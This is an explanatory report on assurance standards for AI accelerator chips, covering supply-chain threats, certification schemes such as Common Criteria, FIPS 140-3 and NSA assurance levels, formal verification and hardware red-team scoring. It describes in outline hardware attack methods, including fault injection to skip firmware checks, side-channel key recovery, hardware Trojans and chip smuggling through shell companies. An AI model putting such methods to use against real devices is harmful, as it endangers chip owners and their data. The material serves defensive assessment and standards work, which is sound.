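# Assurance standards for AI chips: red-teaming, tracing where chips were made, and hardware-in-the-loop testing

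## How an AI chip is made and what assurance of it means

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. The largest ones are in data centres, and smaller ones steer cars and drones. An assurance standard for such chips would set out the evidence a buyer, a regulator or a foreign government should see before relying on one. The evidence could come from testers who attack the chip, from a checkable record of its manufacture, and from tests that connect the real chip to a simulation of its surroundings.

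No single international standard of this kind exists for AI chips, although older certification schemes and military guidance contain parts of one. At a workshop in January 2026, engineers and officials were still asking for common terminology, tiers of assurance and guidance on AI hardware, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

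### From design to data centre

Many companies handle a single chip such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. Its package holds two large compute dies, which are pieces of patterned silicon cut from a wafer, and eight stacks of memory, according to the trade outlet I-Connect007's coverage of the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. Peddie's *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out* puts the transistor count at 208 billion. Nobody will check each transistor on every finished chip, so confidence in the product depends heavily on the steps that produced it.

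The industry has no agreed list of those steps, as Matthew Areno of Intel acknowledged at an earlier NIST workshop, summarised in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). Areno drew up a list of seven. The steps below roughly follow his order, with a few split up.

The first step is design, in which NVIDIA's engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language. An insider, or an intruder in the company's computers, could change or copy that text. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) considers the designer the most dangerous party for deliberate sabotage, because a designer knows the chip well enough to hide a malicious circuit that is triggered only by an input that almost never occurs. The paper rates the threat from 0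 to 10. It gives a 10 when a corrupt designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together, an 8 when the manufacturer isn't involved, and a 6 when the designer isn't. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they rank the threats without measuring how much they differ. The ranking nonetheless conflicts with the common view that the foreign factory is the main problem.

Chip designers buy much of a modern chip's design from other companies as ready-made circuit blocks, called third-party IP. These blocks do standard jobs such as encryption or connecting to memory, and a vendor could hide a function in one. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on custom chips that requires designers to treat purchased cryptographic blocks as untrusted and verify them independently, according to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*.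 PQShield sells cryptographic blocks.

A block can also be free of sabotage and still be unsafe in the chip it is built into. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to plan tests of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, and then ran the tests in simulation. The module that receives configuration commands accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had the privilege to make them, and 30 of them reached the accelerator's internal units (the last went to an unused address). Whether the missing check is a vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip. It does no harm if another circuit filters requests before they reach the module, and only the company that integrates the block can know whether one does.

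Design software then turns the description into logic gates, and the gates into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory will print. The programs are huge, come from outside vendors, and touch every part of the chip, so a tampered tool could add circuitry that no engineer wrote. A mask shop converts the layout into photomasks, the plates through which light prints each layer onto silicon. Its staff could alter the pattern, and they hold a complete copy of it that is worth stealing.

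TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), prints the wafers. By mid-2026 its plant in Phoenix, Arizona, was making Blackwell wafers in volume, according to NVIDIA, so two chips with the same name may now come from different continents. A foundry could add or change circuits, but Rekhi and colleagues think its changes are easier to detect than a designer's because it has to fit them into a finished layout. A foundry could also make extra wafers and secretly sell the chips.

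Packaging joins the compute dies to memory stacks from other manufacturers. In October 2025 the Arizona wafers still had to go to Taiwan for this, because all of TSMC's plants for this type of packaging were there. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip supply, counts logic wafers, packaging and stacked memory as separate components, each with its own manufacturing lag. Each also gives someone another opportunity to make a swap. Rekhi and colleagues say that nobody can insert a malicious circuit into a chip once packaging begins. That seems right for a single die, but in a package like Blackwell's, a dishonest packager could replace a whole die without altering any.

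Next, a test house checks that each chip works. It cannot add a circuit, but it can pass chips that should fail, which is why Rekhi and colleagues class testing as security-critical. It can also sell the rejects. Then, during provisioning, someone loads firmware and the secret keys that will identify the chip. Anyone who copies the keys at this point can later make a different device pass for the genuine one.

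Server makers then mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. NVIDIA says that more than a million rack components for Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. The assemblers include Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. An assembler could fit an extra component or load altered firmware. In the best-known allegation of such tampering, the "Big Hack" story, Bloomberg alleged that there were spy chips on server boards. TAME, a forum on trusted microelectronics, acknowledges that the story remains heavily disputed, but also notes reports that attackers compromised equipment in transit.

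Finally, the chip is sold. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, according to its *Annual Review* (2026), so a chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Nobody had altered the chips. Old chips are also a problem, because recyclers sometimes put discarded parts into new hardware.

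No single company can see this whole chain, according to the industry association SEMI. The NSA has published guidance on threats to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one use. It sorts the ways an adversary could compromise an ASIC into 18 categories, including the design requirements, the company's IT systems, the design software and third-party blocks, as Intelligence Community News reports in *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The NSA wrote the guidance for government systems and probably didn't have GPUs on general sale in mind, but the manufacturing steps are much the same.

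Smuggling and counterfeiting certainly happen, but the evidence on malicious circuits is mixed. SEMI calls the threat tangible, while MITRE's *CAPEC-539*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack patterns, rates its likelihood low and its severity high. The insertions that Rekhi and colleagues cite are research demonstrations, not discoveries in commercial products. The NSA weighs each threat by the access, technical complexity and resources it needs, its likely effect, and how reliably an adversary could aim it at a particular target and time, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*. On those factors, sabotaging a mass-market GPU at the foundry looks expensive compared with diverting a shipment, which takes a shell company. Sabotage also looks poorly targeted, since an altered mask puts the same circuit into every chip printed from it,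 whoever buys them.

### What assurance means

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a device does what it should and nothing harmful. Nenni (2025), in *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance*, adds that the evidence should support an assurance case, an explicit argument from particular findings to the claim.

Security is resistance to attack, and reliability is freedom from accidental failure. Assurance means having grounds to believe that a chip has these properties. A chip can be secure and reliable without anyone outside the factory having such grounds. A very reliable chip can also contain sabotage, because a malicious circuit causes no failures while it is dormant.

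Another approach is to vet a supplier and then rely on it. US defence policy, as quoted by The Aerospace Corporation, requires chips custom-made for military use to come from an accredited "Trusted" supplier. This approach has limited use for AI chips because most design companies own no factory and depend on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced processes. Rambus, which sells security circuits, interprets the NSA's August 2026 reports as a framework for cases this approach cannot cover.

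Five technical terms come up constantly in this field.

The *root of trust* is the small part of a chip that must work correctly for all its other security checks to be reliable. It typically consists of permanent code and a key. At power-up, this code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system, but nothing checks the root itself. Peter Mell of NIST told the 2024 workshop that people had long perceived hardware as an unchangeable root of trust, even though engineers design and program it with software, so in some sense "hardware is software". Mell had found little public evidence of hardware bugs, compared with thousands of software bugs a year. He presented this as a shortage of data, and it should not be taken as evidence that hardware is sound.

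*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint (a hash) of its firmware, signs the fingerprint and the number together with a private key that never leaves the chip, and sends back the result. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. According to CNAS, Google already uses this kind of mechanism to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. But a valid signature proves only that something with the right key produced it. If a thief copied the key during provisioning, or if someone altered the circuit underneath the firmware, the answer can still pass these checks.

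A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which activates under some rare condition, and a payload, which then leaks a secret or disables the chip. Ordinary testing is unlikely to activate a well-designed trigger. If the trigger requires one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) of them.

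A *side channel* leaks information through physical effects such as power use, timing or radiation. An attacker might record a chip's power use over many encryptions, guess part of the key, predict how power use would vary if the guess were right, and keep the guess that best fits the recordings. On an AI chip, an attacker can also steal the model's parameters and the data passing through it. Side-channel attacks mostly happen while the chip is in use, whereas Trojans are inserted during design or manufacture.

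*Fault injection* means deliberately disturbing a device to see whether it fails or drops its protections. Briefly lowering the supply voltage at the right moment can make a processor skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction would have rejected unsigned firmware, that firmware runs. Memory faults can be just as useful to an attacker. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory.

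### Who needs assurance, and of what

A company that buys accelerators for a data centre wants to know whether the chips are genuine and not counterfeits from the distribution channels, whether their firmware is intact, and whether they will keep its models and its customers' data private. It has a strong reason to cooperate with the tests because it loses the most if a chip is bad.

A defence ministry matches its assurance effort to the damage that would follow if the chip failed or an enemy subverted it. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* bases its levels of hardware assurance on the national impact of losing the whole system and on how critical the component is to that system.

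An export-control agency needs to know where a chip is now and who has it. In December 2024, CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported that neither exporters nor US Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to find this out after export. Lawmakers have since considered location checks. Here the evidence no longer protects the buyer, who may try to defeat the checks and has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

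The maker of a vehicle or drone needs to know whether the on-board computer will keep control of the machine. Even a chip that no laboratory can break into is useless to this customer if it applies the brakes too late. The computer has to respond correctly within a few milliseconds, including when a camera fails or a sensor reading makes no sense.

Assurance is hardest when one state wants to check whether another is keeping an agreement on AI. CNAS suggests that functions built into AI chips could help verify compliance, for instance by reporting how much computing a chip has done. The checking state needs to know that the report is true even though its rival owns the chip and can open it up, and CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The inspected state fears that the reporting function lets foreign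 spies in, and can point to the NSA's Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials. Both states therefore need assurance about the same circuit, and have little reason to trust each other's claims about it.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Red-teaming* here means attacking hardware, though in AI safety the word more often refers to writing prompts that make a language model misbehave. *Provenance* means who designed, made, packaged and tested a chip, and where. *Hardware-in-the-loop* (HIL) simulation is a test in which real hardware exchanges signals with a real-time simulation of its surroundings.

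| Evidence | How people obtain it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware red-teaming | Specialists attack sample chips with probes, voltage glitches, lasers or hostile software | Whether particular attacks work on the sample, and how much skill, time and equipment they take | Attacks nobody tried; whether other chips match the sample |
| Provenance record | Each company in the chain records and signs what it did to an identified chip | Who handled the chip, where and when | Whether the signers were truthful; whether the design was sound to begin with |
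| HIL simulation | Engineers wire the chip to a simulated vehicle, drone or other system and run it through normal and faulty conditions | Whether it behaves correctly, and in time, in those conditions | Conditions outside the simulation; hidden functions that the test does not trigger |

Each party will want a different mix of evidence. The vehicle maker relies on hardware-in-the-loop results, which are almost no use to the export-control agency. The agency needs custody records that continue after the sale. It also needs red-team results, because a chip's report of its own location is only as reliable as the chip's defenses against an owner trying to falsify it.

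A well-hidden hardware Trojan could get past red-teaming, hardware-in-the-loop testing and provenance tracing. Red-teamers may never find its trigger, a simulated drive is even less likely to set it off, and a provenance record shows only which companies could have planted the Trojan. Finding it may require inspecting the silicon and comparing it with a design file or a verified sample.

Red-teamers often damage or destroy the samples they test, so the chip they tested is almost never the one that goes into service. Their findings apply to a shipment only if someone can show that the sample and the shipped chips share a design, a manufacturing route and a firmware version. The red team depends on the provenance record to show this.

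## Assurance levels and certification schemes

A certificate has to identify a chip precisely enough for a buyer to tell whether the delivered chip matches the one the testers attacked. Evaluators call the exact product, version and configuration the *target of evaluation*. "Blackwell GPU" would be too loose a target, since chips under that name come from plants on two continents and run many versions of firmware. A usable definition would list the revision of each die, the packaging plant, the firmware version, the security settings and anything excluded from the evaluation. Buyers should read the exclusions first because, for example, if a vendor excludes the memory stacks, an attack through the memory doesn't count against the certificate.

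A standard also has to state which attackers the chip should withstand, what evidence the vendor must provide, who judges that evidence, and what makes the certificate lapse. The description of the attackers should include when they strike, because Rekhi and colleagues note that attackers can exploit some vulnerabilities only at certain stages of the supply chain. The judge could be the vendor, the customer, a laboratory or a government. A certificate might lapse on a fixed date, when the firmware changes, or when someone publishes an attack that the evaluators did not consider.

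### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the most general existing scheme and can apply to almost any computing product. The vendor first writes a *security target*, a document that defines what will be evaluated, lists the threats, and describes the functions that counter them. The vendor submits this with samples, manuals, design documents and its own test results. A licensed laboratory, usually a private company that the vendor pays, examines the documents, repeats some of the tests and tries its own attacks. A national body, such as Germany's BSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

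Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators test the product against a description of its functions. From EAL4, they also see the source code or, for a chip, the circuit description. EAL6 adds a mathematical model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and high-level design, with a proof that the two agree. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor has added requirements beyond those of the level. Chips for bank cards and passports are typically certified at EAL4+ to EAL6+.

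An EAL measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how well the product resists attack. The certificate establishes that one version of the product, configured as its manual instructs, meets the requirements in its own security target. Many security targets for data-centre equipment assume a locked room and a trustworthy administrator, so a certificate based on them gives no assurance to an export-control agency whose adversary is the equipment's owner. Some certified chips have later turned out to have serious flaws even under the conditions their certificates covered.

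*Protection profiles* limit the vendor's freedom to choose an easy target. A profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, which governments or industry groups write before any vendor applies. Smart-card chips have had one for many years. In 2022 BSI certified another for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, which is similar to the root of trust in an AI accelerator. No profile for a complete data-centre accelerator appears to exist, so two GPU makers could both earn EAL4 certificates for meeting quite different requirements.

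### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Its technical requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The vendor submits the module, its design documents and a public security policy to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory runs the encryption algorithms on inputs with known answers, inspects how the module stores and erases keys, and tests its physical protection. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

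The standard has four security levels. A Level 1 module needs sound algorithms but no special physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 adds stronger enclosures and, if the module has a cover that can open, circuits that erase the keys when it does. A Level 4 module must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use for fault injection. The scheme is weak on side channels. When NIST issued the supporting documents in 2020, it approved no metrics for testing resistance to them.

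A FIPS certificate normally lasts five years and covers only the cryptographic module, so an accelerator could have a flawless Level 3 encryption block and still let one customer read another's data from shared memory. Validation can also lag behind AI chip releases, because vendors have often waited a year or more for a review and NVIDIA brings out a new generation of data-centre GPUs roughly once a year. A security fix to validated firmware may need another submission.

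### The European scheme

EUCC, the European Union's version of Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and replaces separate national schemes. Vendors submit much the same material as before, and an accredited laboratory evaluates it. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed. A national authority must be involved in certification at the "high" level, and vendors cannot assess themselves at either level.

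EUCC's main addition is continued monitoring after certification. The holder must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse whether they affect the product and tell the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Certificates normally last at most five years, but new attacks on GPUs are appearing much more often than that, so monitoring suits AI chips better than an expiry date alone.

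The regulation generally reserves its two most demanding grades of attack testing for product types that have an established evaluation method, such as smart cards, or a suitable protection profile. A secure block inside an accelerator might qualify, but the whole accelerator probably wouldn't until somebody writes a profile for it.

### What the certificates on AI chips cover

Among chips that run neural networks, phone and laptop processors have the clearest certificates, which cover the security block next to the neural-network hardware. In 2019 BSI issued an EAL4+ certificate for the secure processing unit in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone chip that also has an AI engine. Apple's processors have a neural engine and a separate Secure Enclave, and their FIPS certificates cover the Enclave's key store.

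No flagship data-centre GPU appears to hold a Common Criteria certificate as a complete product. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs encrypt traffic to and from the main processor and sign attestation reports. A FIPS certificate could cover those functions without covering the arithmetic units or the memory. A vendor can also call a chip "FIPS-compliant" without any laboratory having tested it, so a buyer who sees the phrase in a brochure should look for the exact hardware revision and firmware version on NIST's public list.

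Car chips often have certificates for functional safety, which concerns accidental failure. In 2020 the inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed NVIDIA's Xavier, a processor for self-driving cars, against ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. A carmaker can learn a good deal about random faults and design errors from such an assessment, but very little about sabotage.

### The US levels of hardware assurance

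Common Criteria and FIPS evaluators mostly examine finished products, although Common Criteria also covers development sites at its middle and upper levels. The US defence scheme focuses on sabotage during design and manufacture. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three assurance levels for custom chips, including ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits customers can configure after manufacture. The NSA wrote it with the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of defence laboratories and offices.

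To choose an assurance level, a military programme first considers what would happen if the system failed. Level 1 is for systems whose failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability but leave essential military operations available. Level 2 is for systems whose failure would have grave consequences, but backups could take over and the failure wouldn't cascade through other systems. Level 3 is for systems whose failure might threaten the government's existence or spread immediately across the armed forces. A senior acquisition official makes the final decision.

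The programme then assesses how much each component matters to the system. In a Level 3 aircraft, NSA would start every critical component at Level 3 and lower some after analysis. A component can drop to Level 2 if its loss would cause only partial, acceptable degradation, and to Level 1 if the effect would be negligible. But even a simple power controller could shut everything down, so the guidance forbids giving a networked component a lower level than any other component that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it.

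The level determines which attacks the programme must counter, and each level includes the threats from the levels below it. JFAC rates attacks on their cost to the attacker (access, technology and investment) and their usefulness (value of effect and targetability).

| Factor | Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | One easy way in, such as a network connected to the internet | One well-guarded way in, such as an isolated network, or several easy ones | Several well-guarded ways in, at different points in the chain |
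| Technology | Public tools and published research | Methods that research has shown to work but that need further development | Methods that look feasible but that nobody may have built |
| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years of specialist work | Up to 50 person-years across many disciplines | A coordinated national programme |
| Value of effect | Disables or takes over the system | Plants a weakness for a later attack | Degrades performance in a general way |
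| Targetability | The attacker controls when and where it takes effect | It reaches only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | The attacker can hardly predict or control the outcome |

The first column is stricter than it looks because any foreign-owned company in the supply chain, or even a single American employee without a security clearance, counts as an easy access point. By that definition, NVIDIA's design offices and TSMC's plants have many easy access points. A commercial AI chip could meet Level 1 only if its makers had some way to catch a lone insider using ordinary design software.

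Whether foundry sabotage of a mass-market GPU is targetable depends on how it is triggered, so it can't be dismissed across the board as too indiscriminate to matter. If an altered mask makes every chip fail at some unpredictable time, the attack is blind and only a Level 3 programme has to worry about it. But if the added circuit activates only on a secret signal that the attacker can send to one data centre, the attack is fully targetable, and a change to the same mask could fall under Level 1. The NSA notes that even a change in the chip's operating environment can serve as the trigger.

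The NSA considers a component to have reached its level only while the approved protections are in place, which is a sensible rule. The scheme's weak point is that the programme itself chooses those protections and runs the analysis. JFAC's laboratories can help, but the guidance describes no independent examination or public certificate like those in Common Criteria. This may be enough within one defence department, but a foreign buyer would have nothing to inspect.

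### The ASIC guidance of August 2026

In August 2026 the NSA and JFAC applied the scheme to ASICs in two reports, a threat catalogue and a guide to Level 1. The catalogue lists countermeasures for 18 categories of threat. The guide rates each threat on the five factors and gives several options for dealing with it.

According to Rambus, the threats affect the design requirements, design scripts, the foundry's process data, wafer production, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. A falsified manual could presumably lead a customer to leave a protection off, even if no one had tampered with the chip.

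The rule on "Trusted" suppliers still applies unless a programme requests a waiver, and the programme should add its own validation wherever an unaccredited company does part of the work. Rambus lists the measures the guide discusses, including protected design environments, limits on who may change a design file, and criteria for accepting a file from the previous stage. PQShield adds a check of the final layout after it has been sent to the foundry, to confirm that side-channel protections are still there.

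Accounts differ on how binding the guide is. PQShield writes that Level 1 "mandates" the layout check, but the NSA's announcement, as Intelligence Community News reprinted it, describes multiple mitigation options from which users can tailor a solution. The announcement is the better authority, and under it two chips could both reach Level 1 on quite different evidence. For other countries to rely on a certificate, it would have to list the options the programme chose.

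Much of the scheme is still unwritten. The NSA finished guides to all three levels for FPGAs by June 2023, but its December 2026 publication list has only the Level 1 guide for ASICs. In 2022 it also anticipated three guides for commercial off-the-shelf chips, and none is on the list. Buyers of ordinary GPUs would need those guides, because these buyers cannot dictate who works on the design or demand the vendor's files.

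### What single-die guidance leaves out

The ASIC guide mainly addresses single-die packages. Multi-chip modules and 3D packages are outside its primary scope, although parts of the guidance may apply to them. This is a large gap for multi-die AI accelerators such as Blackwell.

Even if a laboratory has examined Blackwell's two compute dies and each memory maker has vouched for its stacks, somebody still has to show that the packager installed those parts and not substitutes. The dies also exchange data over links inside the package. If the design treats all of that data as trustworthy, one bad part could corrupt the other parts or read their data. Testing each part by itself might not reveal this fault.

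The NSA's 2022 rule on trusted connections suggests what a multi-die guide might require. If a memory stack has an unfiltered connection to a compute die, both should have the same level of assurance. Every part of the package would then need the same evidence as its most critical part, unless the designers put a filter between them, such as encryption with an integrity check on data in memory. Rambus similarly argues that the package as a whole shouldn't automatically count as the security boundary. The argument is sound, although Rambus has a commercial interest in it because it sells circuits for drawing tighter boundaries.

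The guide also excludes firmware and software, and it mostly treats confidentiality as a separate security matter. These limits make sense for a document about sabotaged circuits, but for an AI accelerator they leave out the code that performs attestation and the theft of model parameters, which many owners worry about most. FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria can cover part of what is missing, so a standard for AI chips would have to combine schemes that different bodies wrote for different purposes.

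### What NIST's workshop asked for

In September 2026 NIST published the outcomes of its January workshop as Internal Report 8615, which sets out five priority areas:

- unified standards and governance, with common terms, compatible trust models, tiers of assurance, and guidance on AI hardware and on chiplets (small dies that designers combine in one package)
- security, provenance and traceability throughout a chip's life, by means such as cryptographic identities, attestation and lists of software components
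- a stronger supply chain, with economic incentives such as purchasing rules and pilot programmes
- verification that scales and continues after sale, including formal methods, AI-assisted analysis and fuzzing (bombarding a device with malformed inputs)
- workforce training and collaboration

The third item may matter most in practice, because vendors bear the cost of evaluation and most GPU customers haven't demanded it. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, suggest that suitable purchasing requirements, pilots and public-private partnerships could lower the economic barriers. FIPS 140 is an encouraging precedent, since vendors pursue its certificates largely because US federal agencies must buy validated cryptography.

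The agenda from NIST (2026) lists speakers from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell much of the world's chip-design software. Any check of a modern design needs their help, but they would profit from rules that require more checking, and an assurance standard should also examine their tools.

The five areas are priorities for future work and do not include tests that a chip could pass or fail. NIST also intended the workshop to start a national discussion of a security framework for the semiconductor development life cycle. Neither effort has yet produced a certification scheme.

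### Machine-checked proof

Formal methods, which appear in NIST's fourth area, can provide the strongest evidence about a design. A proof covers every input, not just the ones somebody tested. A small, well-understood program checks each step, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Consider the open-source NVIDIA design from the previous section, in which a module accepted configuration commands without checking the sender's privilege. Suppose that engineers add the missing check. They could send the same 31 requests again and see that the module blocks them all, but a thirty-second might still get through. To prove that none can, they look for a statement *I* about the circuit's internal state, called an invariant, that satisfies three conditions:

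1. *I* is true when the circuit starts.
2. If *I* is true in one clock cycle, it is true in the next, whatever the input.
3. Whenever *I* is true, no unprivileged request reaches an internal unit.

The first two conditions make *I* true in every cycle, by induction, and the third then ensures that the bad event never happens. If a sequence of inputs can get past the check, the proof attempt fails at one of the conditions, and the software can often produce such a sequence.

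Proof software can also avoid the 585 years of guessing it would take to find a Trojan with a 64-bit trigger. It treats the input as an unknown and analyzes all its possible values together. If some value makes the circuit break the stated rule, the software can solve for that value, provided the design is small enough for it to finish.

A proof covers only the rules that engineers state, so a proof that no unprivileged request gets through gives no evidence about whether the chip contains a Trojan that leaks a key through its power use. The proof also applies to a description of the circuit rather than the finished chip. Software can compare that description with the logic gates and the layout, but a foundry could still manufacture a different circuit, and only an inspection of the silicon would reveal the change.

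Cost has kept formal proofs rare outside a few critical parts. Chipmakers have long used them for arithmetic units, where mistakes are expensive and the correct answer is easy to define. Software has been harder to verify. The best-known example of verified software, the seL4 operating-system kernel, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify.

Language models are lowering this cost because they can now write many proofs that used to need specialists. Their mistakes do little harm, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow.

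Easier proofs of software would help verify an accelerator's firmware, which the ASIC guide excludes. The same approach should work for circuits, since engineers can describe a circuit's behaviour in the same mathematical terms. A new standard could reasonably require proofs for the root of trust, though this would have seemed excessive a few years ago. People would still have to decide which properties to prove, and a laboratory should spend much of its time reviewing that choice.

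### An illustration in three tiers

The table below sketches how a standard might combine these schemes. No government or standards body has adopted it. The first column covers an inference card used to answer queries in a company's own data centre, the second covers an accelerator used to train large models in a shared data centre, and the third covers a small chip that reports to a foreign inspector how much computing a data centre has done.

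| Requirement (illustrative) | Tier 1: inference card | Tier 2: training accelerator | Tier 3: treaty-verification chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target of evaluation | Root of trust, firmware and encryption | The whole package, with every die and the links between them, plus firmware | The complete chip, its firmware, its keys and its enclosure |
| Attacker | A remote intruder or thief with public tools and up to 6 person-years | A supplier's insider or a hostile customer, with up to 50 person-years | The owner's government, with the chip in its hands and a national programme |
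| Design evidence | Security target; FIPS 140-3 Level 2 for the cryptography | Circuit description open to the laboratory; proofs for the root of trust | Proofs for the whole reporting function, which both states can recheck |
| Manufacturing evidence | Signed records from packaging onward | Signed records for each die from the wafer onward | The same, plus physical inspection of randomly chosen chips |
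| Attack testing | Known attacks on a few samples | An independent red team with the design documents | A separate red team from each state |
| Judge | Accredited laboratory | Laboratory and national certification body | Both states, each with its own laboratory |
| Lapse | After five years, or after an unreviewed firmware change | After two years, an unreviewed firmware change, or a new attack within the attacker's budget | After any unapproved change, or if yearly sampling finds a mismatch |

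The attackers' budgets come from the NSA's thresholds. The time limits are guesses. Training accelerators have a shorter one because their designs and the attacks on them change quickly. An inference card that steers a drone would also need hardware-in-the-loop test results.

Tier 3 has the strictest requirements but may be easier to satisfy than Tier 2, because designers can keep the reporting chip small, use an older manufacturing process, and leave out anything they cannot prove correct or inspect. A leading training accelerator has to be fast and has hundreds of billions of transistors, so its designers cannot do the same. Tier 3's weak point is outside the chip, because even a perfect reporting chip is useless if the owner can run accelerators that aren't connected to it.

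The first two tiers are also less distinct than they appear in the table. An operator can use the same GPU for inference one week and training the next, so the tier has to depend on use, as it does in the NSA's scheme. But manufacturers would need to choose a tier years earlier, while designing the chip. If an inference card had an unfiltered connection to a training cluster, the NSA's rule on trusted connections would put the card in Tier 2 as well.

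## How a hardware red-team evaluation is run and scored

Laboratories that test smart-card chips have a well-developed method for attacking a chip and scoring the result. No equivalent appears to exist for AI accelerators, so a standard would probably start from the smart-card method. Most of it applies to AI accelerators, but its sample sizes suit products that cost a few euros, and a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands.

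### The order of work

The vendor and the testers first agree on the target of evaluation and the attacker's access. The attacker might be a cloud customer who can only run software on the chip, a technician with an hour in the server room, or an owner who can keep the chip in a laboratory for years. That choice determines which findings count. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the scoring guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives two examples. If a card issuer cancels a lost card's keys within days, an attack that takes a week is no use to a thief. But an attack could be worth a year's work if all the cards share a system-wide key.

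The testers then need sample chips, which vendors normally supply for a Common Criteria evaluation. A vendor could pick its best ones, but testers can avoid this by buying chips at random from ordinary distributors. They need several because some tests destroy the chip and some attacks succeed only in a fraction of attempts. A hundred GPUs at around $30,000 each would cost $3 million, so evaluators of accelerators will have to test fewer and may miss a fault that appears in one chip in fifty.

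Next, the two sides decide whether the testers see the design. Seeing it gives the testers more time to attack the chip, although a blind test looks more realistic because most attackers don't have the vendor's files. ENISA expects testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, while a real attacker can take years. Testers who spend that time working out what the circuit does will not get far with attacking it. Vendors can also lend them *open samples*, which are chips that run any test program or have some protections switched off. The testers look for weak spots on these and then go back to the real product. Withholding such help would be hard to justify in a standard, because the scoring can correct for it.

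Before touching the chip, the testers review its design and firmware to learn where the keys are, who can change the configuration, how the chip checks an update, and which factory test functions are still there. Language models can also help with this review. Hasan and colleagues had them list what needed protecting in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator and describe the threats, then plan the tests.

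The laboratory work that follows covers several classes of attack:

- **Side channels.** Testers check whether the chip's physical signals depend on a secret. In a *profiled* attack, they first learn what the leak looks like on a copy of the chip whose key they know.
- **Fault injection.** Besides changing the voltage, they try heat, light and electromagnetic pulses. They look for skipped checks, and also for wrong results that give away part of a key.
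- **Debug access.** They try to reach the ports and test modes that engineers used in the factory.
- **Physical probing.** They remove the packaging and try to read or rewire signals inside the chip, or to disconnect the sensors that should detect tampering.

ENISA also lists attacks on random-number generators and on the separation between applications. Attacks on separation matter for a GPU that several cloud customers share.

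The testers score their findings and report them to the vendor and the certification body. All three agree on a publication date, and the testers attack the repaired product again. Hardware is difficult to repair because a flaw in the silicon may require a new revision of the chip. A standard therefore has to state what happens to the certificate of chips already installed.

### Points for the cost of an attack

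*Attack potential* is a score for the effort an attack takes. Laboratories score the effort of finding the attack and the effort of repeating it on another chip, then add the two scores. They assume that a different person repeats the attack, using full instructions from the finder. If the finder extracts a master key that all the chips share, repeating the attack adds no points.

The table gives the points from the February 2025 text of version 2. ENISA lists the final text as applicable since 16 December 2025. In each pair, the first number is for finding the attack and the second is for repeating it.

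| Factor | Points (finding/repeating) |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0; shared under a confidentiality agreement 2/2; limited to certain teams 4/3; strictly need-to-know 6/5 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 chips 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
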